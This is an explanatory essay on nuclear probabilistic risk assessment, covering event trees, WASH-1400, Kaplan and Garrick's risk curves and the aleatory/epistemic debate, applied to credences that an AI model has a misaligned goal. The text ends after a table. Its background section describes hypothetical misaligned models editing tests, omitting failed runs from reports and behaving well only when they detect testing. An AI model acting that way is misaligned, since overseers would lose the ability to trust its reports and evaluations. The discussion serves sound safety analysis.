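# Probability of frequency: the nuclear risk framework and the credence that an AI model has a misaligned goal

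## Background: failure rates, degrees of belief and hidden goals

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants rely on statements such as "this pump fails to start about once in a thousand demands", which is roughly right for the electric pumps in American plants. People who assess AI safety have begun to make statements such as "there is a 5% chance that this trained model has a misaligned goal", meaning a persistent aim that conflicts with what its developers intend. The first number is a failure rate and the second is a degree of belief, but they are easy to confuse.

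A pump's failure rate of one in a thousand and a 5% probability that an AI model has a misaligned goal do not appear to be the same kind of number. Operators start a pump many times, in tests and in actual use, and can count how often it fails to start. Risk analysts call the share of attempts that fail a frequency. A trained model is a single object. If "misaligned goal" has a clear enough meaning, the model either has one or doesn't, and the 5% measures how strongly somebody believes that it does, rather than how often it does. A degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, is called a credence.

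In ordinary speech, "probability" can mean either a rate or a degree of belief, and specialists have long fought over the word. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) quoted his late colleague Stanley Kaplan, who said the battles were so bitter that people often compared them to religious wars. Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two of the engineers who shaped nuclear risk analysis, used "probability" for the degree of belief and "frequency" for the rate.

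### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency reliably by counting them, so engineers calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list possible accident sequences, quantify how often each would occur and how severe its consequences would be, and state the uncertainty. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, by the analyst Brian Johnson, divides the work into four steps: defining the end states of interest, such as damage to the reactor core; identifying the initiating events that could lead to them; drawing diagrams that connect the events to the end states; and putting in the numbers.

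One of those diagrams, the event tree, starts from an initiating event and branches at each safety system that should respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its normal supply of cooling water once every ten years. An emergency pump should then start, but it fails once in a thousand demands. If it fails, a backup system should take over, but that fails once in a hundred demands.

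| Emergency pump | Backup system | Outcome | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts | not needed | core safe | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 |
| fails | works | core safe | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 |
| fails | fails | core damage | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 |

This path leads to core damage once in a million years of operation. In a real study, analysts follow thousands of paths and add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. Johnson puts the typical total for reactors now running in the United States at about one in 100,000 per year. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has set a goal of one in 10,000.

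When a system has almost no failure record, analysts estimate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A fault tree starts at the failure and works backwards through its possible causes. *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reproduces an early example from Bell Labs for a household water heater. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to lift and at least one of the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve also fails. In symbols, F = A(B + C + D), where multiplying stands for "and" and adding for "or". If each part fails once in a hundred times, the tank bursts about three times in ten thousand.

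This multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a fault that also disables the backup, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The backup then fails about 11% of the time when needed, up from 1%, and core damage becomes eleven times as frequent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Wellock, the NRC's historian, mentions one at a West German reactor, where a manufacturing defect disabled the emergency shutdown relays.

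Estimates that handle such dependence differently can differ by many orders of magnitude. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, estimated that emergency shutdown failed about once in a thousand demands. General Electric, the manufacturer, claimed less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000, the lowest of which was still more than ten billion times General Electric's.

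### The 1975 study and its error bands

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the risk from all American commercial reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

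American plants of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but that record was almost useless as a check on the estimate. Even if the true rate had been one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about four in five. The estimate therefore relied on the trees, component data and a good deal of engineering judgement.

The executive summary nonetheless presented its estimates with considerable confidence. Its charts gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five either way. Applied to the core-melt figure, that means a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. The summary also said that an accident at any of 100 reactors that killed 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteor strike on an American population centre that killed as many. Wellock writes that critics objected strongly to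 these comparisons because they set well-measured risks such as air crashes beside highly uncertain ones.

After Congressman Morris Udall wrote with misgivings, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the event trees and fault trees sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much." They blamed thin data, poor statistics, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across stages of the calculation. They also found mistakes that overstated the risk, since the study gave operators no credit for their ability to improvise in an emergency. Lewis made the same complaint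 on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. In accompanying orders, the Commission told staff to show the wide range of uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear risks with others. It still supported PRA and wanted more of it.

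Not everyone accepted the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the Lewis review with earlier ones by the utilities' own Electric Power Research Institute. It argued that the study's numbers were, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably quite pessimistic. If that is right, the error bands were wide enough to cover the possibility that the risk was higher than estimated, which matters most for safety. But Lewis and colleagues thought nobody was yet in a position to make that kind of claim.

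The two sides of the dispute could have agreed on the best estimate, one in 20,000, and still disagreed about how much anyone knew, which a single number cannot show. In 2014, Garrick traced much of the early resistance to PRA to a statistical view of the world, in which a question cannot be answered without enough data. He quoted Kaplan's description of probability as "the science of handling the lack of data".

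### A coin of unknown bias

Analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, from aleatory uncertainty, which concerns variation from trial to trial that the analysis treats as random. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two types of coin that look identical. One type lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. If someone draws a coin, her uncertainty about which type she holds is epistemic. Her uncertainty about how the next toss will land, given the type, is aleatory.

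Before the first toss, her probability of heads is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin, so the choice of coin doesn't matter for a bet on one toss. It matters for a bet on two heads in a row, which have a probability of 25% with a fair coin and ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 34% with the drawn coin. Suppose she tosses the drawn coin ten times and sees eight heads. The odds that it is the heads-heavy type rise to 4,096 to 1, so she has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. The next toss will still come up tails about one time in five, and more tosses won't change that.

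The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the analyst. A physicist who measured the thumb and the air well enough might predict each coin toss, and would then have less reason to call the outcome random. For practical purposes, though, much the same distinction applies to the pump. Whether it starts on the next demand is an aleatory uncertainty, while whether its true failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 300 is an epistemic one. Critics of WASH-1400 found that it understated the epistemic uncertainty.

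If someone tosses an ordinary coin once and covers it before anyone looks, it has already landed heads or tails. An onlooker can reasonably have a 50% credence in heads, but that figure describes the onlooker's ignorance, and the covered coin has no rate of being heads. The claim about the trained model seems similar, because training has finished and we have yet to find out what it produced.

### What a misaligned goal would be

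An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training begins with arbitrary weights, and a program adjusts them in small steps. At first the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Later they make it produce more of the answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not directly choose the internal process that produces high-scoring answers, and more than one process might produce them.

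For example, a model might be trained to write software and score well whenever its code passes a set of tests. The developers want working code. The model might come out of training with that aim, or with the aim of making the tests pass by any available means. The two aims lead to nearly the same behaviour as long as the tests are good and the model can't change them. If the model has access to the test files, the test-passing aim gives it a reason to edit them.

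This differs from an occasional error. A model that misreads a date or invents a reference has gone wrong, and users can count such slips per thousand questions much as operators count failed pump starts. A misaligned goal would connect the model's conduct in quite different situations. The same model might edit a test on one occasion, leave a failed run out of its report on another, and argue against a stricter check on a third, because each of these serves the same end. It might also do nothing wrong for months for want of an opportunity, in which case its clean record would be a poor guide to what it would do when an opportunity came. (Real models may turn out to have goals only loosely or by degrees. The yes-or-no claim is then a simplification, but it is the claim people attach credences to.)

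Apart from the overlap between aims, good behaviour is weak evidence here because a capable model may be able to tell a test from real use. If it has a misaligned goal and recognises that its developers would retrain it if they found out, behaving well in tests is a good way to keep the goal. A pump doesn't change its behaviour because it is being tested, so a thousand successful starts under realistic conditions are evidence against a high failure rate, whatever the pump is like inside.

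Suppose a tester has a 5% credence that a model has a misaligned goal, and that a model without one would certainly pass a given safety test. If a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the credence to about 0.5%. If it would pass nine times in ten, the credence falls only to about 4.5%. Repeating the test need not help much, since whatever got the model through once will probably get it through again. How much a pass lowers the credence therefore depends on how a misaligned model would behave, which is a large part of what the tester does not know. Developers can inspect every weight, but they have no dependable method for inferring a model's goal from them.

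None of this makes the 5% meaningless. Lewis and colleagues, who were critical of unsupported numbers, pointed out that subjective probabilities can be reliable when they come from people with long experience of the system. In their example, the final odds in a horse race are just the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet over many races they match the results very well. But bettors find out who won every race and adjust. Nobody has a comparable record of guessing trained models' goals and later establishing for certain what they were, so there is much less basis for trusting a credence about the next model.

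AI developers who publish judgements about their models would already benefit from a disciplined way to state both a credence and how well founded it is. A framework from nuclear risk analysis, set out by Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, may help. The analyst spreads a degree of belief over the possible values of a failure rate, such as a pump's, so that a reader can see both the best estimate and the uncertainty around it. But a single trained model seems to have no comparable rate, since it either has a misaligned goal or doesn't, and nobody can yet check which. It is therefore an open question whether a framework made for unknown failure rates can express a belief about one hidden fact.

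## Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition of risk that they hoped would reduce confusion in public disputes as well as in engineering reports. They first distinguish risk from uncertainty and from hazard. Risk requires both uncertainty and possible damage. A woman who has inherited either one or two million dollars, and is waiting for the auditors to work out which, is uncertain but not at risk, because neither amount would harm her. A hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner, though never zero.

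Risk also depends on what the observer knows. In a case from Los Angeles, somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that some other, absolute kind exists, and they thought every attempt to pin that kind down ends with somebody else's perception. (The snake was there whatever anyone believed, of course. The observers differ in how much they know about the mailbox.)

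### A list of triplets

On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list. Each line is a triplet (s, p, x), consisting of a scenario, its probability and a measure of its damage, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Take an invented chemical plant that has at most one accident a year.

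| Scenario (s) | Probability in a year (p) | Damage (x) | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.09 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Fire | 0.009 | $10 million | 0.01 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | $500 million | 0.001 |

The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up, so 0.01 is the chance of either a fire or an explosion. A plot of these sums against damage forms a staircase that descends to the right. Each scenario is a category of events. Leaks, for example, come in many sizes that cause slightly different amounts of damage. Kaplan and Garrick therefore smooth the staircase into a continuous "risk curve". The best-known examples at the time were the charts in WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study.

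People often define risk as probability times consequence. In the invented plant, that gives $90,000 a year each for leaks and fires, though a leak is a routine nuisance and a fire, which costs ten times as much, is not. The total is $680,000 a year, mostly from an explosion that has a 96% chance of not happening in 40 years of operation. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to call risk "probability and consequence", and to treat the entire curve, rather than its average, as the risk.

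Damage can also have more than one dimension, such as deaths and lost property, in which case the risk curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table, from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail, that gives the probability of at least a given number of people receiving at least a given dose of radiation.

### Separate words for rates and beliefs

People have long disagreed about whether a probability, such as the p in each triplet, is a rate or a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick held that both sides were right about different things, so they gave the two ideas separate names. They define a frequency as the outcome of an experiment with repeated trials, even if the experiment is imaginary or has not yet been run. They define a probability as a numerical measure of a state of knowledge, such as an engineer's confidence that a pump will start tonight or that its failure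 rate is below one in 500.

A number for confidence is useful only if other people know what it means. Kaplan and Garrick assume that a person can compare any two uncertain statements and say which is more likely, or that they are equally likely. They then define a scale using a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, thoroughly mixed, from which a blindfolded person will draw one. Everyone has much the same confidence that the number will be 632 or less, and people agree to call that confidence "probability 0.632". If a racegoer gives her horse a probability of 0.632, listeners know she is as confident that it will win as that the coupon's number will be 632 or less.

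The basket can also help a person find her own probability. She chooses between a prize if the horse wins and the same prize if she draws a coupon numbered 300 or less. If she prefers to back the horse, the cutoff is raised until she no longer cares which offer she gets. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues describe an equivalent standard with an urn of coloured balls, and a different one based on the price a person would accept for either side of a bet. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) takes a similar approach in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which recommends comparing an uncertainty with situations whose odds people already understand in the same way, such as coin tosses.

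Kaplan and Garrick use frequency only to calibrate the probability scale, much as a reference weight calibrates a scale in kilograms. The race happens once, and nobody has to imagine running it again. They say the scale also applies to one-time events for which there is no frequency information. A tester's 5% credence that a trained model has a misaligned goal is therefore a probability in their sense, expressing the confidence she would have in drawing a coupon numbered 50 or less from coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

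The basket gives the 5% a meaning but doesn't make it accurate or show whether it comes from years of research or a hunch. Flage and colleagues write a probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K the background knowledge, to stress that two analysts can reach the same number from very different K. One may have plenty of data and reliable models, and the other little more than strong assumptions. Flage and colleagues therefore want decision makers to receive a description of K along with the number.

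Kaplan and Garrick thought that probabilities describe a state of mind but could still be objective in one respect. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. This claim is hard to test, because two experts never have exactly the same background, and a defender can attribute any disagreement to that difference. It also helps little in a dispute like the one over WASH-1400, where reviewers who had read the same study disagreed about how much to trust its figures.

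### From one number to a curve

Someone about to toss a coin can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, which is a single number. They can also ask what share of 10,000 tosses would come up heads. Kaplan and Garrick call this share φ. It is a frequency that nobody knows yet, so the answer is a probability curve, p(φ), over the possible shares. The area under the curve between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, is the probability that between 40% and 60% of the tosses come up heads.

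They then state that the curve yields the number, without spelling out why. Suppose that somebody has tossed the coin 10,000 times, written each result on a slip of paper and told you only that 7,000 of the slips say heads. You have no reason to expect heads to come early or late in the series. Your probability that the opening toss was heads is then 0.7, just as if you were drawing a slip from the lottery basket. In general, if you knew the share was φ, your probability of heads on any particular toss would be φ. Since you don't know the share, you weight each possible value by how probable you think it is and add up the results:

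P = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean frequency given by the curve. This assumes that the order of the tosses makes no difference to your beliefs about them, a property statisticians call exchangeability. The inference would fail for a soft coin that bends a little with every toss, because early tosses would be weaker evidence about late ones than about each other, and the next toss would not be typical of the 10,000. Flage and colleagues give the same derivation for an infinite exchangeable series.

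A curve cannot be worked out from its mean, because many curves have the same mean. Suppose Ana is sure that her coin is fair. Her curve for the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is a narrow spike with about 95% of its area between 0.49 and 0.51. Ben has a bent coin and considers every share of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, so his curve is flat. Both curves have a mean of 0.5.

| Probability of | Ana's fair coin | Ben's bent coin |
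|---|---|---|
| heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads on the next two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| heads on the next ten tosses | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

For two heads in a row, the formula averages φ² instead of φ. That average equals the square of the mean plus the variance, which measures the curve's spread. Ben's flat curve has a variance of 1/12, which raises his answer from 1/4 to 1/3. A listener who hears only "0.5" from each of them can't tell how spread out their curves are or what they would answer for two heads.

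### The level 2 definition

When analysts present a risk curve, someone usually asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick note that this was also the Lewis review group's main criticism of WASH-1400. But the curve already expresses the analysts' confidence, so the person seems to be asking how confident they are in their confidence, and it is hard to see what that means. Kaplan and Garrick answer the question with the method they used for the coin. They imagine taking the same course of action many times and recording how often each scenario occurs. For an unplanned turbine shutdown at a particular plant, they imagine running that plant for millions of years.

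The records of this experiment would give each scenario a definite frequency φ, measured in occurrences per trial. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analysts are uncertain what φ would turn out to be, and they express that uncertainty as a probability curve. Each p in the list becomes a p(φ):

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

This is their "level 2" definition of risk, and the list with single probabilities is level 1. If the damage is also uncertain, a joint distribution over φ and x replaces the separate terms. The audience's question is now clearly about how confident the analysts are about a frequency.

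Each possible outcome of the imagined experiment would produce its own risk curve, so the analysts have a family of curves, which they label by percentile. A reader picks a level of damage and finds the height of, for example, the curve marked 0.90 at that level. That height is a frequency, and the analysts are 90% confident that damage at least that severe would occur no more often than that.

Suppose the engineers at the chemical plant are 90% sure that the explosion would occur once in 10,000 years. They assign the other 10% to a design flaw in a valve, which would raise the frequency to 91 times in 10,000 years. The mean frequency is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001 per year, the figure in the table. The 90th percentile is only 0.0001, a tenth of the mean, because the higher frequency lies just above that percentile. An engineer who reported only the 90th percentile would therefore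 leave out the possibility that accounts for 91% of the mean, while the mean alone would be a frequency that nobody believes is the true one.

Averaging the frequencies at each amount of damage gives back the level 1 curve, so an analyst who moves to level 2 loses no information. But the arithmetic is harder. An analyst can't find how often any of several accidents would happen by adding their 90th percentiles, because the frequencies are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges at once. The paper's appendix combines the full distributions instead, and has a separate formula for frequencies that depend on one another.

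Comparing two designs also becomes harder, because one may have more small accidents and fewer large ones, so that neither is riskier at every level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce each family of curves to one number by assigning a value to every level of damage, but they warn that this throws away a great deal of information. They would rather show the decision maker both families and the difference in cost, then ask whether the safer-looking design is worth it.

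### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A list of accidents can never be complete, and critics of WASH-1400 said they were worried less about the scenarios in the study than about those missing from it. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding one more scenario to the list, N + 1, for everything the analysts have not thought of. The analysts then have to estimate a probability for this category, and they always have some evidence. No accident in the category has happened so far, since otherwise it would have its own line. From this record, they can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to derive a probability curve for the category's frequency, just as they would for an ordinary scenario.

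The extra line also helps make the likelihoods sum to one. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) objects that likelihoods attached to a list of scenarios are not probabilities unless they sum to one, and that Kaplan and Garrick's definition doesn't guarantee this. The likelihoods in the chemical plant's table sum to only 0.1. An analyst can fix this by adding a line for a year without accidents and another for unlisted accidents, and by making sure that no two lines overlap, as Kaplan and Garrick ask.

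It is less clear how well the extra line answers the critics. A clean record, such as the 200 reactor-years that had passed without a core melt, is weak evidence about accidents that would be rare anyway, so the curve would depend mostly on what the analysts believed beforehand. The triplet also needs a figure for damage, and Kaplan and Garrick give no method for estimating it for an accident that nobody can describe.

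*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an analysis has the right categories and variables, from aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Standard checks don't capture it, because even an average over several models covers only the models somebody has specified. The extra line at least makes analysts write down how much they have allowed for their own omissions, so readers can dispute the amount.

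### Whether there are two kinds of uncertainty

Later analysts matched Kaplan and Garrick's frequency φ to aleatory uncertainty, or random variation, and the curve over it to epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick did not use the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" in 1981. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, describe a broad consensus on this matching among reactor analysts. They interpret a component's chance of failing on demand as the share of a large imagined population of equivalent components that would fail. Several prominent risk analysts have nonetheless doubted that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are two different kinds of uncertainty.

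George Apostolakis, whom Kaplan and Garrick thank in their acknowledgements, argued in 1990 that there is only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from not knowing whether a proposition is true. In a passage that Flage and colleagues quote, he concludes, "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." He holds that analysts distinguish between probabilities only because it helps them investigate complex phenomena.

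This view is closer to Kaplan and Garrick's than it may look, since for them, too, probability always measures belief, but it differs on what φ stands for. If Apostolakis is right, an engineer who says that a pump fails once in 1,000 demands is stating how strongly she would expect the next start to fail if she accepted a particular model and knew the value of its parameter. She is not reporting a second, random kind of uncertainty. The triplets, the curves and the averaging formula still apply. But an analyst can no longer justify separating φ from p(φ) by saying that the distinction exists in nature, and has to show that it makes the problem easier to think about.

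Some analysts do not use φ. *A predictive Bayesian approach to risk analysis in health care* rejects "fictional parameters" and true probabilities, and assigns probabilities only to observable quantities, such as the number of accidents in a specified set of operations. Kaplan and Garrick's 10,000 coin tosses would qualify, because a person could carry them out in a day or two, but a single plant running for millions of years would not. Analysts could keep the list of scenarios, but the curves would have to cover counts of future events instead of an ideal long-run rate.

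In *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, Winkler (1996) wrote that at a very basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty", and that attempts to divide it into types are questionable. Flage and colleagues report that he considered the distinction fundamentally flawed but useful in practice. He thought it drew attention to real modelling problems: how to structure a model, how to assess probabilities, what information to gather and how sensitive the results are to the inputs. He would have preferred to address those problems directly.

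On Winkler's view, the curve p(φ) is worth drawing whenever it helps with one of them. Before placing a large bet, Ben should pay for a few trial tosses of his bent coin, because they could change his probability a good deal. Ana would be wasting her money on trial tosses, because they would barely change hers. They can both see this from their curves without a theory of two kinds of uncertainty.

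*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues from the opposite direction that the dominance of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information, because Bayesians describe both with single probability distributions. Researchers who share this view have proposed other ways to represent ignorance, such as ranges of probabilities. Flage and colleagues say that risk analysts have not broadly accepted these alternatives, and that one of the main objections is that the resulting numbers lack a clear practical meaning. Kaplan and Garrick use the lottery basket to give their probabilities such a meaning.

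Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, let the modeller decide which kind an uncertainty is. It is epistemic if she sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she doesn't. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when the model changes, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about noise. An uncertainty treated as aleatory can also have an epistemic part. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that engineers treat the wind on a building as random, but estimate its statistics from past records and may get them wrong.

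Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the sorting useful, partly because shared ignorance can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose a company runs two chemical plants of the design described above, with the same valve in each. Given the true frequency, explosions at the two plants are independent. Multiplying the mean frequencies gives a chance of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, that both explode in the same year. But if the valve has a flaw, both plants have it, so the correct calculation averages φ² over the two possibilities. This gives 0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.0091², or about eight in a million. An analyst who kept only the mean would underestimate the chance by a factor of about eight.

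If the sorting depends on the model, so does the shape of p(φ), though its mean need not. If someone repeated a fair coin toss 10,000 times in the usual careless way, the share of heads would be close to a half, so p(φ) is a narrow spike at 0.5. If they instead repeated one particular toss with exactly the same flick, height and air, the coin would land the same way up every time. φ is then either 0 or 1, and p(φ) puts half its weight on each. Both curves give that toss a 0.5 probability of heads. They differ because the imagined repetitions hold different features fixed, while the coin and the onlooker's knowledge stay the same.

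Unwin and colleagues tested whether such choices affect a real engineering study. They used a physical model of a reactor weld that joins two different metals and can crack through corrosion to simulate the pressure at which the weld would rupture. An outer loop drew values for the epistemic inputs, and for each draw an inner loop ran through the aleatory ones. They then reclassified some of the inputs and compared the results. The classification shouldn't matter when an analyst pools all the simulated pressures, but it does matter for a summary such as "we are 95% confident that no more than one weld in twenty ruptures below this pressure", which treats the two loops differently. Unwin and colleagues concluded from this limited test that the insights decision makers rely on would probably not, in general, hold after a reclassification.

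The level 2 definition has a practical problem, because "the same course of action, many times" doesn't specify what stays the same. If a weld has a hidden flaw, the imagined repetitions could all use that weld, which makes the flaw part of what the analyst doesn't know about φ, or each could use a fresh weld from the same factory, which makes the flaw part of the variation that φ averages over. An analyst who reports a curve therefore has to say which kind of repetition she means, and for a single trained model it is not obvious what that would be.

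## How reactor studies build a distribution over a frequency

In a reactor study, the imagined repetitions are usually years of operation at one plant in its present condition. These repetitions define the frequency φ. The analyst draws an initial curve p(φ) from engineering knowledge and revises it as operating records come in. She later combines hundreds of such curves into one for the whole plant.

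### A median and an error factor

Suppose an engineer has to estimate how often a large cooling pipe will rupture, and nobody has ever seen one rupture. Her best guess is once in 100,000 years, but she wouldn't be surprised if the true frequency were ten times higher or lower. She represents this uncertainty by drawing a bell curve over the logarithm of the frequency, where equal distances stand for equal factors. The frequency itself then has what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. If she drew the bell curve over the frequency instead, a curve wide enough to reach ten times her guess would also cover negative frequencies.

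Two numbers fix a lognormal curve. One is its median, m, and the other is its error factor (EF), the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645 and mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. An error factor of 10 gives σ ≈ 1.40 and a mean about 2.7 times the median. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the NRC's research office, work through a curve with these same numbers. The mean, 2.7 in 100,000 years, lies at the 76th percentile. The peak of the curve, its most likely value, is only 1.4 in a million.

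The mean exceeds the median because the curve is symmetrical in factors, while an average adds up amounts. A frequency ten times the median is higher by nine ruptures per 100,000 years, and a frequency of a tenth of the median is lower by only 0.9. The gap grows quickly as the engineer becomes less sure:

| Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile, per million years | Median | Mean | Chance that the true frequency is below the mean |
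|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 to 30 | 10 | 12.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 to 100 | 10 | 27 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.33 to 300 | 10 | 85 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 92% |

An engineer who widens her error factor because she is less certain raises the mean, even if her best guess stays the same. With an error factor of 10, about 40% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the curve. Nobody has data on that part, and its shape follows from the choice of a lognormal curve.

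### What a clean record establishes

Suppose that plants with such pipes then run for 100 reactor-years without a rupture. If ruptures occur independently at a constant frequency φ, the number k in T years follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = (φT)ᵏ e^(−φT) / k!

For k = 0 this is just e^(−φT), which gives the following chances of a clean record:

| True frequency per year | Chance of no rupture in 100 reactor-years |
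|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against a frequency of one in ten, and fairly strong evidence against three in a hundred. But it barely helps distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, which is the range the engineer cares about.

To update her curve, she uses Bayes' theorem. She multiplies the height of the curve at each frequency by the probability of the record at that frequency, then rescales the result so that its area is one. A computer can do this for a lognormal curve. If she starts instead with a gamma distribution, another lopsided curve over positive numbers, she can do it by hand. A gamma curve has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/β. After k events in T years, the new curve is also a gamma, with parameters α + k and β + T, so the new mean is

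(α + k) / (β + T)

Using a gamma distribution with parameters α and β is equivalent to having already seen α events in β reactor-years. With α = 0.5 and β = 18,500, it has the same mean as her lognormal, 2.7 in 100,000. After 100 reactor-years without a rupture, the mean falls to 0.5/18,600, a drop of about half a percent. A single rupture in that time would have tripled it. To halve the mean without seeing a rupture, she would need 18,500 more reactor-years, or 185 years from a fleet of 100 reactors.

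With so little evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the starting curve. Siu and colleagues show this for large early releases, accidents in which radioactive material escapes before the authorities can protect people nearby. American plants had none in 3,839 reactor-years up to the end of 2013. Analysts sometimes begin with a standard curve meant to represent ignorance, and Siu and colleagues tried three of the several that exist. Their formulas give mean frequencies of about 130, 22 and 9 per million reactor-years. The lowest comes from a curve that already assumed a mean of 10 per million, a round number taken from earlier risk studies.

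They warn that these curves are suitable only when there is enough data to outweigh them. For a real decision based on weak evidence, they want a starting curve that represents what people know about the plant, perhaps drawn from a formal survey of experts. This is sensible, but the result then depends almost entirely on the experts' judgement.

The same 3,839 reactor-years include one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, which is enough to set the scale of the curve, though not precisely. Starting from one of the three ignorance curves, Siu and colleagues get a mean of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a median of about 1.8 in 10,000. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about 1 in 100,000 and 8 in 10,000, a 60-fold range.

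### Borrowing from other plants

Analysts learn more from events that happen often enough to count. In the invented plant from the background section, core damage begins with a loss of normal cooling water, which occurs about once in ten years. Ten years at one plant will usually produce only a few losses, so analysts also want to use records from other plants. But plants differ, and an analyst who simply pools the records treats a badly maintained plant as though it had the same frequency of losses as a well maintained one.

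The usual solution is to apply Bayes' theorem in two stages. The analyst first uses records from all the plants to estimate a population curve, which describes how the frequency varies from plant to plant. She then takes that curve as the starting point for her own plant and updates it with that plant's record.

Suppose the industry has many plants, each with ten years of records, and they average one loss of cooling water apiece. If all had the same frequency, chance alone would give the counts a variance of 1, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. The actual variance is 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from real differences between plants, and a gamma curve with α = 2 and β = 20 reproduces both the average and the spread. The analyst can now update it for individual plants:

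| Losses in ten years at this plant | Frequency from its own record alone | Mean after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per year | 0.067 per year |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

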